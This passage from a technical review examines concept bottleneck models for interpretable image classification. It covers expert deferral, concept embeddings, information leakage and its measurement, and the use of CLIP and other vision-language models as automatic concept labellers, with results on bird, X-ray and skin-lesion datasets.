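Here q is the penalty for consulting the expert. Suppose q is 0.05 and the model is wrong about a certain kind of wing 10% of the time. If the expert is wrong 4% of the time, the average penalty for deferring is 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09, which is slightly better than the model's 0.10. If the expert is wrong 8% of the time, the average penalty for deferring is 0.13, so the model's own prediction should be used. Minimising the average penalty directly is impractical, so the researchers used a smoother loss and proved that, under certain conditions, it has the same best solution.

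In a test of the method on bird images, simulated experts always knew the species but made mistakes about attributes, based on how unsure the original annotators had been. Letting the model defer attributes as well as species was no better than letting it defer species alone. This result comes from only one dataset, but it suggests that the gains in earlier simulations depended heavily on perfect answers. When the penalty for consulting the expert was low, accuracy was close to 100% because the expert named nearly every bird.

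Even a correct answer about a concept fixes only the prediction for that image. Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024) point out in *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* that the concept predictor keeps its flaw and may repeat the mistake on the next patient. Their method adds the corrected labels to the training data and estimates how retraining would change the weights, without retraining the whole model.

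### More than one number per concept

An ordinary bottleneck passes on one number per concept, which may discard useful detail. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replaced each number with a vector, called a concept embedding. For every concept, the network computes one vector v⁺ for "present" and another v⁻ for "absent", and mixes them according to the predicted probability p:

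v = p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

Suppose v⁺ = (2, 1), v⁻ = (0, −1) and p = 0.1 for a striped breast. The mixture is then (0.2, −0.8). If a birder sees the stripes and sets p to 1, the class predictor receives (2, 1) instead. To prepare the class predictor for such corrections, the researchers replaced a random quarter of the predicted probabilities with the true values during training.

With 16 numbers per concept, the model classified 77.1% of the birds correctly, compared with 73.4% for an otherwise similar network without concept labels and 73.0% for an ordinary joint bottleneck. These results are not comparable with the 82.5% that Koh and colleagues' standard network reached, because the study used a different base network. The embeddings also helped on photographs of faces for which the concept list lacked two of the eight attributes that defined the class. Accuracy was 30.6%, compared with 26.8%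 without concepts and 25.1% for the ordinary bottleneck.

The drawback of the more accurate embedding model is leakage, meaning that its vectors contain information beyond the values of the concepts. This is easiest to see in a test with two yes-or-no concepts, where the class was "yes" if exactly one of them was true. No weighted sum of the two values can separate these cases, and the ordinary bottleneck, whose class predictor was a weighted sum, scored 51.4%, about as good as guessing. The embedding model also used a weighted sum but scored 99.2%, so its vectors, which the network computes separately for each image, must have contained more than the two values.

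Leakage may also explain why the embedding model tolerated a few wrong corrections better than ordinary bottlenecks did. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that even the vector for the wrong value contains information about the class. This helps when an expert makes a mistake, but it also means the listed concept values explain less of the decision.

In *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) try to make some of this hidden content readable. They train sparse autoencoders on the vectors of a trained embedding model and treat each feature they find as a possible sub-concept. For example, the vectors for "contains vegetables" might separate into onions and carrots, although nobody had labelled either. A person names each sub-concept from example images, and a new model learns to predict both the original concepts and the sub-concepts.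 Hill and colleagues report that the new model's accuracy was competitive and that correcting its predictions at either level improved it.

### Accuracy in recent work

Hu and colleagues write that bottleneck models are still often less accurate than the networks they are based on. The 2026 survey by Knab and colleagues lists two central challenges: the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and deciding which concepts to use and where to get them.

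The two problems are connected, because a bottleneck preserves accuracy only if the concepts capture everything in the image that matters for the class. Pugnana and colleagues tested a concept model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, using 16 concepts that could not distinguish a deer from a cat. When the penalty for consulting a person was highest, the model was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a model that could also consult a person but did not use concepts. With no penalty, the concept model was right 98.4% of the time, and the person chose the class for about 18% of the images.

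Adding concepts or using a more complex class predictor can close such a gap, but Knab and colleagues note that both changes make the model harder to interpret. A birder can check a handful of attributes before accepting a species, but is unlikely to check all 112.

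## Do concept units mean what their names say?

Concept units often encode more than the concepts they are named after. A unit named "striped breast" can match its labels well and still pass other information about the species to the class predictor, a problem called leakage. The unit can also get the right value from the bird's head or back, because the labels describe the species rather than the photograph. There is good evidence for leakage and more indirect evidence for the labelling problem. Researchers disagree about whether all leakage needs to be removed.

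### How leakage works

Suppose two equally common bird species, A and B, both lack stripes. The concept predictor outputs "striped" at 0.10 for every bird of species A and at 0.20 for every bird of species B. A person would read both values as "absent", which is correct. The class predictor computes

score = 100 × (c − 0.15)

and chooses B if the score is positive. Species A gets −5 and species B gets +5, so the model always tells them apart. Yet the explanation for both birds is "no stripes", which can't be why the answers differ.

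Rounding the concept's value to 0 gives both species a score of −15, and the model classifies every bird as species A. If a birder confirms that a bird of species B has no stripes and corrects the value to 0, the model also changes its correct answer, B, to A.

Joint training encourages this kind of code. If the concept value is 0.10 for both species, the concept loss is 0.105 per bird, and the class predictor does no better than chance, with a class loss of 0.693. Raising the value to 0.20 for species B adds 0.059 to the average concept loss but cuts the class loss to 0.007, so the total falls even if the two losses are weighted equally. With the concept-loss weight of 0.01 that Koh and colleagues used for birds, the code adds only about 0.0006 to the weighted concept loss.

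Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found strong leakage on the knee X-rays. They trained models with only one concept each and compared them with a predictor that received the true value of that concept. The predictor's error on the grade was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Joint models with a single predicted concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten. A unit named after one clinical finding therefore held most of the network's information about the overall grade. Independent and sequential models had errors much closer to those of the predictor that received the true value.

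### Incomplete concept lists

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the bottleneck's assumption, that the class depends on the image only through the listed concepts, as

I(Y; X | C) = 0

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The formula means that once the concepts C are known, the image X provides no further information about the class Y.

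Suppose four bird species are equally common, so identifying one takes 2 bits of information. If the listed concepts only separate the species into two pairs, they supply 1 bit, and the other is available only from the rest of the image. Knab and colleagues point out that a bottleneck model must then either lose that information or leak it. Havasi and colleagues measure the problem with a completeness score. It is the information about the species in the concepts divided by the information in the concepts and image together, or 1/2 in this example.

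Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, deliberately used an incomplete list of concepts. In their artificial data, the class was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concept labels for only the first two. When those two have the same sign, they determine the class. When their signs differ, which happens half the time, the class depends on the third number, and a prediction from the two concepts is no better than chance. The best possible accuracy from the two concepts is therefore 75%.

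Joint models exceeded 90% unless the concept loss had a high weight. Each of the two units also predicted the sign of the third number with an AUROC of about 0.75, although the numbers were independent, so a pure unit would have scored 0.5. Mahinpei and colleagues then added a third, unlabeled unit, hoping it would learn the missing concept. It did not do so reliably, and the two named units still contained information about that concept.

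### Information from irrelevant concepts

Leakage can also occur when the concept predictor learns without any class labels. Mahinpei and colleagues trained one network to predict whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using data that contained neither, so the correct answer to both questions was always "no". They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two predicted probabilities. The second network was right 69% of the time, whereas constant concept predictions would have allowed only 50%.

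The probabilities varied slightly with the shape of the digit, and the second network learned to use this variation. The probabilities for "is 4" closely followed the main direction in which the images differed, and position along that direction alone separated odd from even digits with 86% accuracy.

Even meaningless concepts worked. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues defined each concept by a random weighted sum of the pixels, with images below some threshold labelled "true" and the rest "false". They compared class predictors that received yes-or-no values with others that received predicted probabilities. The task was again to tell odd from even, this time with the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7:

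| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network reached 99% directly from the pixels. Yes-or-no values removed much of the extra information, but 100 of them still described the images well enough for 78% accuracy. High accuracy through a bottleneck is therefore weak evidence that its concepts are the right reasons for the class. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, a 2024 paper, also warns that irrelevant concepts can leak information even when their values are only yes or no.

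### Passing on only yes or no

Havasi and colleagues tried to keep the protection that yes-or-no concepts provide without losing accuracy. Their "hard" model randomly sets each concept to present or absent according to its predicted probability, predicts the class, and averages the predictions over 200 such draws. The class predictor trains only on true yes-or-no labels, so it cannot learn to treat concept values such as 0.10 and 0.20 as different signals.

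Drawing concepts separately can produce contradictory combinations. If a wing is either black or brown and the network gives each colour 50%, half of the draws produce a wing with both colours or neither. Havasi and colleagues therefore also built an autoregressive version, which predicts each concept based on the ones already drawn, so once it has drawn "black" it can rule out "brown".

On the bird photographs, they counted a concept prediction as correct only if all 112 attributes were right:

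| Model | All attributes right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Probabilities, joint training, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Probabilities, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Yes or no | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes or no, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The first model almost never got every attribute right but usually named the species correctly, which is consistent with it using its concept values as a code for the species. The autoregressive model was nearly as accurate on species and far better on attributes. It also improved steadily when simulated experts corrected its concepts, while the joint models got worse.

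Less leakage doesn't explain all of these gains. It can't account for the rise from 48.1% for the independent model to 68.0% for the plain yes-or-no model, because both train their concept predictors with the same loss. The rise may come from longer training, since Havasi and colleagues trained the yes-or-no model for 150 passes through the data and the independent model for 60. They also gave the yes-or-no models a class predictor with a hidden layer, while the others had a single weighted sum.

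To handle incomplete concept lists, they added a side channel of 100 unnamed yes-or-no units. The model then matched the accuracy of a leaky joint model, and corrections still worked, although the first one or two were less effective. A user can also remove the side channel's contribution and get a prediction based on the named concepts alone. However, *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, also from 2024, says that it is hard to keep the additional information separate from the concepts in such designs.

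### Where concept predictions come from

A unit could be free of leakage and still take its value from the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues made heat maps for individual concepts in the bird models. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg with every method they tried. This happened with both independent and joint training. However, the researchers suspected that existing heat map methods were poorly suited to this test.

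Masking part of the image is a more direct test. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes experiments by Raman and colleagues in which concept models still predicted a concept after the researchers masked the region that showed it. The models must have used something else in the image.

Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a bird species the same attributes, so a song sparrow seen from behind still has the label "striped breast". When the breast is hidden, a network that outputs 0.5 for this attribute has a concept loss of 0.69. If it recognises the species from the back and head and outputs 0.99, the loss is 0.01. Training therefore rewards the network for identifying the species first and deriving the attribute from it. The explanation "song sparrow, because it has a striped breast" would then reverse the order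 of the network's inference.

The results of Havasi and colleagues fit this account. Their autoregressive model got all 112 attributes right in 81.4% of photographs and the species right in 81.7%. The two figures would be almost equal if the model was in effect choosing one species' complete list of attributes. A model that detected every attribute could also produce similar figures, but many photographs don't show every attribute. Havasi and colleagues give the example of a photograph that doesn't show the belly, whose colour would identify the species.

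Rounding doesn't solve this problem, and leakage measures can miss it, because the concept value already agrees with its label. Fixing it would require labels that describe each photograph separately and mark hidden parts as hidden. Automatically generated labels could do this for many images, though with some errors. Better labels would not prevent leakage, since the knee X-rays already have labels for each image and the one-concept models still leaked.

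### Measuring and removing leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms of leakage. Let C_i be the true label of concept i and Ĉ_i the network's representation of it:

inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)

task leakage: I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

In the first, a concept's representation contains more information about another concept than its true label does. In the second, it contains more information about the class than the true label does. The stripes example is task leakage, because the true label "absent" gives no information about whether the bird is A or B, but the predicted value is enough to tell. In real networks, researchers can only estimate these quantities.

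Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the usual training loss. The loss requires each unit to contain its concept but never requires it to contain nothing else. They add a penalty on

I(Z_j; X | C_j)

which is what unit Z_j reveals about the image beyond its own concept. In practice, the penalty pulls the unit towards 3 if a yes-or-no concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and training adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. On a log-odds scale, the values 0.10 and 0.20 from the stripes example are −2.2 and −1.4. The penalty would pull both towards −3, and the noise would blur what remained of the difference.

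To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties out of the concept list. They then calculated how much of the uncertainty about these properties the units removed, beyond what the listed concepts already revealed:

| Dataset and model | Uncertainty removed | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Object shapes, ordinary bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% |
| Object shapes, strongest penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% |
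| Birds, ordinary bottleneck | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Birds, weakest penalty | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Birds, strongest penalty | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On the object-shape data, the ordinary bottleneck predicted every listed concept correctly and named almost every shape, although the concepts contained very little information about shape. A reader would have found no errors in this leaky model's explanations but learned almost nothing about how it recognised the shapes. Almudévar and colleagues don't regard the fall to 24.9% as a defect, because the lower figure reflects what the concepts can support. On birds, a weak penalty did not reduce accuracy, but it also removed little of the extra information.

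Reducing leakage can accompany higher accuracy. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise the total information that the concept layer contains about the image. In a joint model trained on birds, this raised species accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7%. A score for impurities within single concepts fell from 4.69 to about 2.0, and a score for impurities across the whole set of concepts fell from 66.3 to 62.3.

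The penalty did not make up for missing concepts. When Galliamov and colleagues removed the half of the concepts that mattered most for the class, the first score rose to 16.3 without the penalty and 13.3 with it. It is also unclear why the method works. The penalty is meant to reduce how much information the concepts contain about the image, but in some cases the ordinary models' concepts contained less than those of the penalised models. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that ordinary models discard useful information along with the rest.

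### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga observes that real concept lists are usually incomplete. A model that uses such a list can match an ordinary network only if information outside the list reaches the class predictor. He therefore proposes controlling where this information goes instead of removing it.

He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Split each concept's representation into a part C̄_i, which an intervention replaces, and a remainder R_i, which it leaves alone. R stands for all the remainders together, and the subscript −i means "all concepts except i":

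sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localization: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i)

Sufficiency means the remainders contain everything the image shows about the class beyond the listed concepts. Localization means the replaceable part gives the class predictor as much information as the true concept would. In the stripes example, the "striped" unit would be 0 for both species, and a separate unnamed unit would distinguish A from B. A birder could then confirm that a bird has no stripes without changing the predicted species.

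To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

For each training image, the procedure replaces all the predicted concepts with their true values c, leaves the remainders as they are, recomputes the class and penalises any error. He proves that minimising this term achieves sufficiency if interventions change only the concept parts and the class predictor is flexible enough. He has no such proof for localization, but argues that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that when the true concepts are already available in known units, the simplest solution is to read them there and use the remainders for what is missing.

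He tested the idea on birds with only 22 of the 112 attributes. One model used the new term and had 500 unnamed units beside the 22 concept units. It classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model with very little leakage. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.937 and 0.939. Correcting concepts also improved the leaky model, but it did not improve several leaky designs without the new term.

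Both models computed each species' score as a weighted sum, so Espinosa Zarlenga could compare their weights. On average, 4.31 of a species' five largest weights belonged to the same concepts in both models. The overlap was 4.45 between two low-leakage models trained from different random starts, but only 2.01 without the new term. He concludes that the usual measures give no reason to call the leaky model less interpretable.

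These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but they are weaker evidence about interpretability. The five largest weights don't show how much of a score comes from the concepts, because 500 smaller contributions can outweigh five large ones. After several corrections, the leaky model was more accurate than the low-leakage model with all 22 concepts corrected, so the unnamed units must contribute information that the concepts lack.

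Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that with an incomplete list of concepts the low-leakage model can't fully explain its predictions either. That is true for explaining why a bird belongs to a species. But a strict bottleneck has an advantage in explaining why the model gave its answer, because a user can recompute the answer from the 22 concept values, which they can't do with 500 unnamed units.

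The new term also works better for some designs than others. On animal photographs with 9 of 85 attributes, some joint models with one number per concept were more accurate than the low-leakage model at first, but lost accuracy as experts corrected them because each correction overwrote leaked information. On a dataset with only about 20 images per class, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75% of the unnamed units during training to keep them from memorising the images.

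The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, a separate unnamed variable for the information that the concepts lack. This resembles Havasi and colleagues' side channel and Espinosa Zarlenga's remainders. All three designs would keep information unrelated to a concept out of its named unit. A developer who uses one should report accuracy with and without the unnamed part, so that users know how much of it comes from the concepts.

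Shortcuts are a stronger reason for caution. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make shortcuts easier to learn, but he treats them as a general problem of neural networks and does not try to answer the objection. In a strict bottleneck, a hospital's marker on an X-ray can affect the diagnosis only through a concept prediction that a radiologist can check. With unnamed units, the marker can affect the diagnosis directly, even if every named concept is correct. Training with L_int wouldn't prevent this, because using a marker that predicts the diagnosis in the training data lowers this loss too.

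## Can vision-language models replace human concept labels?

Vision-language models can supply concept labels at very little cost, and classifiers built on these labels are often nearly as accurate as unrestricted ones, but the labels are much less reliable. Some of these classifiers stay accurate even when their concepts are random strings of letters, and in one test on skin lesions the automatic concept scores were little better than guessing. A few hundred images labelled by people improved the concepts considerably.

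### From captions to concept scores

The bird dataset has about 3.7 million attribute labels, and few hospitals could ask a radiologist for that many. The work also grows with the number of concepts. Annotating a million photographs for 4,505 concepts, the number in one ImageNet model described below, would take 4.5 billion labels.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, can score any image against any phrase. It has one network for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. The score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings:

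sim(x, t) = E_I(x) · E_T(t) / (‖E_I(x)‖ ‖E_T(t)‖)

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and a photograph of a song sparrow gives (0.6, 0.8). If the phrase "striped breast" gives (0.8, 0.6), its similarity to the photograph is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. If "webbed feet" gives (1, 0), its similarity is 0.6.

CLIP learned its embeddings from hundreds of millions of images with captions. Training takes a batch of image-caption pairs and treats finding the right caption as a classification task:

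L_i = −log [exp(sim(x_i, t_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(x_i, t_j)/τ)]

The sum runs over all captions in the batch, and τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. If the sparrow photograph has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 with the other two, and τ is 0.1, the correct caption gets a probability of 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. A second term applies the same loss to choosing the right image for each caption.

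The contrastive loss is a cross-entropy loss with captions in place of classes. Captions contain far more words than class labels, but the loss doesn't require the network to recognize what any particular word describes. If the caption is "song sparrow on a fence", the network can match it to its image by recognizing the fence rather than the sparrow. The similarity between an image and a text also has no fixed value above which a concept counts as present.

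### A concept bottleneck without concept labels

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen et al., 2023) uses CLIP to add a concept layer to a trained network, the backbone, whose weights stay fixed.

The initial concepts came from the language model GPT-3. For each class, it listed the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and its broader categories. A program then deleted long phrases, near-duplicates, and phrases too similar to a class name, since "lemon" doesn't explain why an image was classified as a lemon. It also deleted phrases that never scored highly on the training images.

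CLIP then scored every training image against every remaining phrase. These scores served as targets for the concept layer, which computes

c = W_c f(x)

from the backbone's features f(x). Training adjusted W_c so that each concept unit rose and fell with CLIP's scores for its phrase. Before comparing the two, the researchers expressed both as standard deviations from their averages and cubed them. An image three standard deviations above average therefore counts as 27, and an image one above counts as 1, so the match depends mainly on images where the concept is most obvious to CLIP. They dropped any concept whose unit matched CLIP's scores poorly on separate images.

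Finally, they trained an output layer on the concept values, with a penalty that set most weights to zero and left 25 to 35 per class. The only human labels in the whole procedure were the class labels. Oikarinen and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Dataset | Unrestricted backbone | Backbone with sparse output layer | Label-free bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (200 species) | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
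| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |
| Scenes (365 types) | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |

Across five datasets, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 5.0 percentage points. An earlier method, the post-hoc concept bottleneck of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, scored only 59.6% with the same bird-classification backbone. It also keeps a trained network and replaces the output layer, but it derives its concepts from labelled examples, as TCAV does, or from CLIP's text embeddings. Using the text embeddings works only if the backbone is CLIP's image network. A hybrid version recovers accuracy by adding a term to the prediction that isn't tied to named concepts.

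Asking for things "commonly seen around" a class can lead to shortcuts, such as using grass as a concept for song sparrows. A reader could at least see the shortcut, and the researchers did not use this prompt for the bird classes.

### Features first, names afterwards

Other methods find features in a network first and name them later. DN-CBM (Rao et al., 2024) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings, then names each feature after the word with the most similar text embedding. *DCBM* (Prasse and Knab, 2025) uses cropped image regions as concepts, taken from about 50 images per class. MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* describes a method that extracts concepts a network has already learned for its task and makes the network use them.

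This order avoids restricting a network to a vocabulary that lacks concepts needed for the task. But a doctor can't choose the vocabulary, and a feature's name may be only the nearest available word. If the word list lacks "streaked", a feature for streaks might be named "striped" or even "sparrow".

### Random strings as concepts

A bottleneck can remain accurate when its concepts are replaced with nonsense, which suggests that its accuracy doesn't depend on their meaning. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) tested random strings such as "hboxpfschan" and words from a Wikipedia page on Roman law. With either list, a model with the same linear design as the label-free bottleneck still classified more than 85% of images correctly on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

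The concept layer and the output layer have no nonlinear function between them, so they amount to a single weighted sum of the backbone's features:

W_F (W_c f(x)) = (W_F W_c) f(x)

Suppose the best score for a class is 2h₁ + h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are features from the backbone, and two meaningless concepts have the values c₁ = h₁ + h₂ and c₂ = h₁ − h₂. The output layer can recover the score exactly as 1.5c₁ + 0.5c₂. With at least as many independent concepts as features, it can recover any weighted sum of the features. The ResNet-50 backbone has 2,048 features, and the random list had 2,500 strings. The label-free ImageNet model had 4,505 concepts on the same type of backbone, although its limit on the weights per class restricts which sums it can recover.

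Tapli and colleagues therefore put a ReLU inside the concept layer, so that the two steps no longer collapse into one. Random strings then reduced accuracy by about 25 points, but it stayed far above the 1% expected from guessing. Like the random concepts of Mahinpei and colleagues, meaningless strings presumably leak information about the image, and a nonlinear layer doesn't remove this leakage.

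With sensible concepts, the repaired nonlinear model was also less accurate than a linear probe, which here means an unrestricted output layer on the same backbone (82.3% compared with 91.3%). Training the bottleneck to imitate the probe's scores raised its accuracy to 85.5%. With the best combination of newer networks, the gap shrank to 0.4 points (96.1% and 96.6%). Tapli and colleagues want comparisons with irrelevant concepts to become standard.

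### Do the automatic labels agree with people?

Some of the generated concepts aren't visible in an image. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir et al., 2026) found explanations from earlier bird models that mentioned where a species breeds, what it eats or which birds it is related to. CLIP still returns a score for such phrases. CLIP can also be wrong about visible concepts, an error that *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, 2026) calls "concept hallucination".

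Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measured how well automatic labels matched human ones. They tested CLIP, the object detector Grounding DINO, and a small version of LLaVA, which answers questions about images. All three received the human-written concept list, so a poor vocabulary couldn't explain the errors. The table gives precision (how often a model's answers are right) and recall (how many of the human answers it reproduces):

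| Model | Rendered 3D shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

These are macro averages, which normally give "present" and "absent" equal weight, so random guessing would have a recall of about 0.5 on the faces and birds, and CLIP was not much better. The poor results on shapes are surprising because concepts like "red" are so simple. Debole and colleagues suspect that artificial images differ too much from the models' training data.

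Grounding DINO's score on birds looks suspiciously high. The usual bird labels describe the species rather than the individual photograph, so a detector that judged each photograph separately should disagree with them more often. The models in this comparison were small or old by late 2026, and stronger ones may label better.

Poor concepts often did not harm classification. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, gives the clearest figures. On birds, the label-free model's concept scores had an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.97 for a bottleneck trained on human labels. Yet the two models' F1 scores for naming the species were almost the same, at 0.67 and 0.69. On faces, the label-free model predicted gender better (0.99 against 0.96) but was much worse at predicting the concepts that were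 supposed to explain the prediction (0.68 against 0.93).

### Object detectors and shorter explanations

VLG-CBM (Srivastava et al., 2024) addresses both the length of the concept list and the quality of the labels. It counts a concept as present only if Grounding DINO draws a box around it with sufficient confidence. It can also train on the boxed regions alone, to make concept predictions depend less on the background.

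The output layer then has a fixed limit on the number of concepts with nonzero weights, for example an average of five per class. This makes the trick with random concepts much harder, because rebuilding an arbitrary weighted sum usually takes many of them. According to Cagliyan and colleagues, VLG-CBM classified 75.8% of the birds correctly with five concepts per class. The unrestricted bird network in the label-free study scored 76.7%. A birder can realistically check five concepts, though five finely graded numbers can still leak information.

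Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several methods on one backbone, a CLIP image network, using 11 datasets. Their own method, PS-CBM, generates concepts from example images as well as class names and merges those that respond to the same images. The unrestricted classifier is again a linear probe:

| Method | Birds | ImageNet | Skin lesions | Average of 11 datasets |
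|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 67.4% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 76.3% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 58.6% | 67.5% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| DN-CBM | 66.6% | 73.1% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| VLG-CBM | 68.0% | 65.7% | 79.8% | 75.8% |
| PS-CBM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 83.4% | 78.4% |

By this measure, the loss of accuracy has mostly disappeared. But it is odd that a bottleneck beats the probe, because if its concept layer is also a weighted sum, it can't express anything the probe can't. One likely reason is that the image-text scores came from a different CLIP network, so the concept labels added information that the probe never received.

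PS-CBM's labels also depend on the class, because a concept counts as present only if the language model listed it for the image's class and CLIP's score is high enough. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats every concept listed for a class as present in all images of that class. Its model beat both a linear probe and a partly retrained version of the same CLIP network, but its labels have the same flaw as the majority-vote bird labels.

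### A few hundred human labels

*Concepts Worth Having* combines a pretrained network's embeddings with a small number of human labels. People label the concepts in 340 training images, and a Gaussian process, a statistical method for interpolating between known examples, estimates the concepts in all the others. The influence of a labelled image depends on its distance d from the new image in the embedding space:

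influence ∝ exp(−d²/2ρ²)

A labelled image at distance ρ has 61% of the influence it would have at distance zero, and one at 3ρ has about 1%. The researchers fit ρ to the data.

On birds, the concept F1 score was 0.82 with CLIP embeddings, compared with 0.79 for VLG-CBM and 0.48 for the label-free model. The score was 0.89 with embeddings from DINOv3, a network trained on images without captions, above the 0.86 of a bottleneck trained on every available concept label. The estimated probabilities were also much better calibrated than those of the other methods, so a user could more easily tell which concepts to check.

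The bird result probably overstates how useful 340 labels are. A random set of 340 photographs would include about 82% of the 200 species, so for most new photographs the method could copy the attributes of a similar-looking bird of the same species.

On skin lesions, three methods that relied on vision-language models alone had concept AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.57. With 340 labelled images, concept AUROC rose to 0.88 for CLIP and 0.92 for DINOv3, about the same as the 0.91 from full supervision. DINOv3 doesn't use language, so the improvement came from human labels and good visual features and didn't require captions. A linear probe on DINOv3, trained on the same number of labelled images, did at least as well.

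The concepts in this dataset are seven types of lesion, and the task is to decide whether a lesion is benign or malignant. These concepts are closer to diagnoses than to visible signs such as "clustered brown dots", so the test doesn't show how well the method would learn those signs. Debole and colleagues compare their method with other bottlenecks but not with an unrestricted classifier on the same embeddings, so their results don't show how much accuracy is lost by using a bottleneck.

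### Captions and automatic naming

Cagliyan and colleagues remove the concept list. A vision-language model writes several descriptions of each image, and a program replaces class names and group terms with neutral words such as "the object". A separate text classifier then predicts the class from the descriptions alone. To find which phrases mattered, the researchers delete each phrase in turn and measure how far the class score falls.

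This caption bottleneck correctly classified 76.9% of the bird images and 73.9% of the ImageNet images. The study didn't compare it with an unrestricted classifier on the caption model's own image features, so these figures don't show how much information the captions lose. The loss seems large on flowers, where the caption bottleneck scored 84.2% and Zhao and colleagues' linear probe on an older CLIP network scored 97.4%.

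Cagliyan and colleagues call the design leakage-free by construction, because the classifier never receives the image. This rules out the usual hidden numerical code. But the caption model might recognise a song sparrow and then describe a typical one, including a striped breast that the photograph doesn't show. Deleting the words "song sparrow" from the caption wouldn't prevent this.

Editing the text changes the classifier's answer. For the 20 bird species that the classifier most often got wrong, adding the correct species' most important phrase to the text raised accuracy from 41.7% to 55.5%. The researchers had to know the correct species to choose the phrase, so the test shows that the classifier uses the text, but it doesn't show that a birder's corrections would help as much.

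*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) returns to discovering features first, but keeps only a few of them. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder and an unrestricted classifier (the teacher) on the same backbone. They then add features to a bottleneck one at a time, choosing those that best explain where it still disagrees with the teacher. Across six image datasets, the bottleneck needed 145 features on average and was only 0.4 points less accurate than the teacher. Because the bottleneck and the teacher share a backbone, this is one of the fairest comparisons available.

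Having so few features makes it practical to name them more carefully. An AI agent can generate or edit images to test a proposed name, for example by changing an object's colour while keeping its shape. This is better evidence than finding the nearest word, since it tests what activates the feature. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check the names, and say verifying them remains an open problem. The bottleneck also copies the teacher's shortcuts, because the program selects features by how well they match the teacher, not by their medical or biological relevance.

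### What has been delegated

In the original concept bottleneck, people chose the concepts and decided whether each one was present. The newer methods use other networks for one or both of these steps. If a label-free model predicts a bone spur on an X-ray, "bone spur" means whatever raises CLIP's score for that phrase. CLIP is also trained end to end, and its hidden features are no easier to interpret than those of the classifier it is meant to explain. A radiologist who doubts the value can compare it with the image, but has no labelling instructions or colleague who labelled the data to consult.

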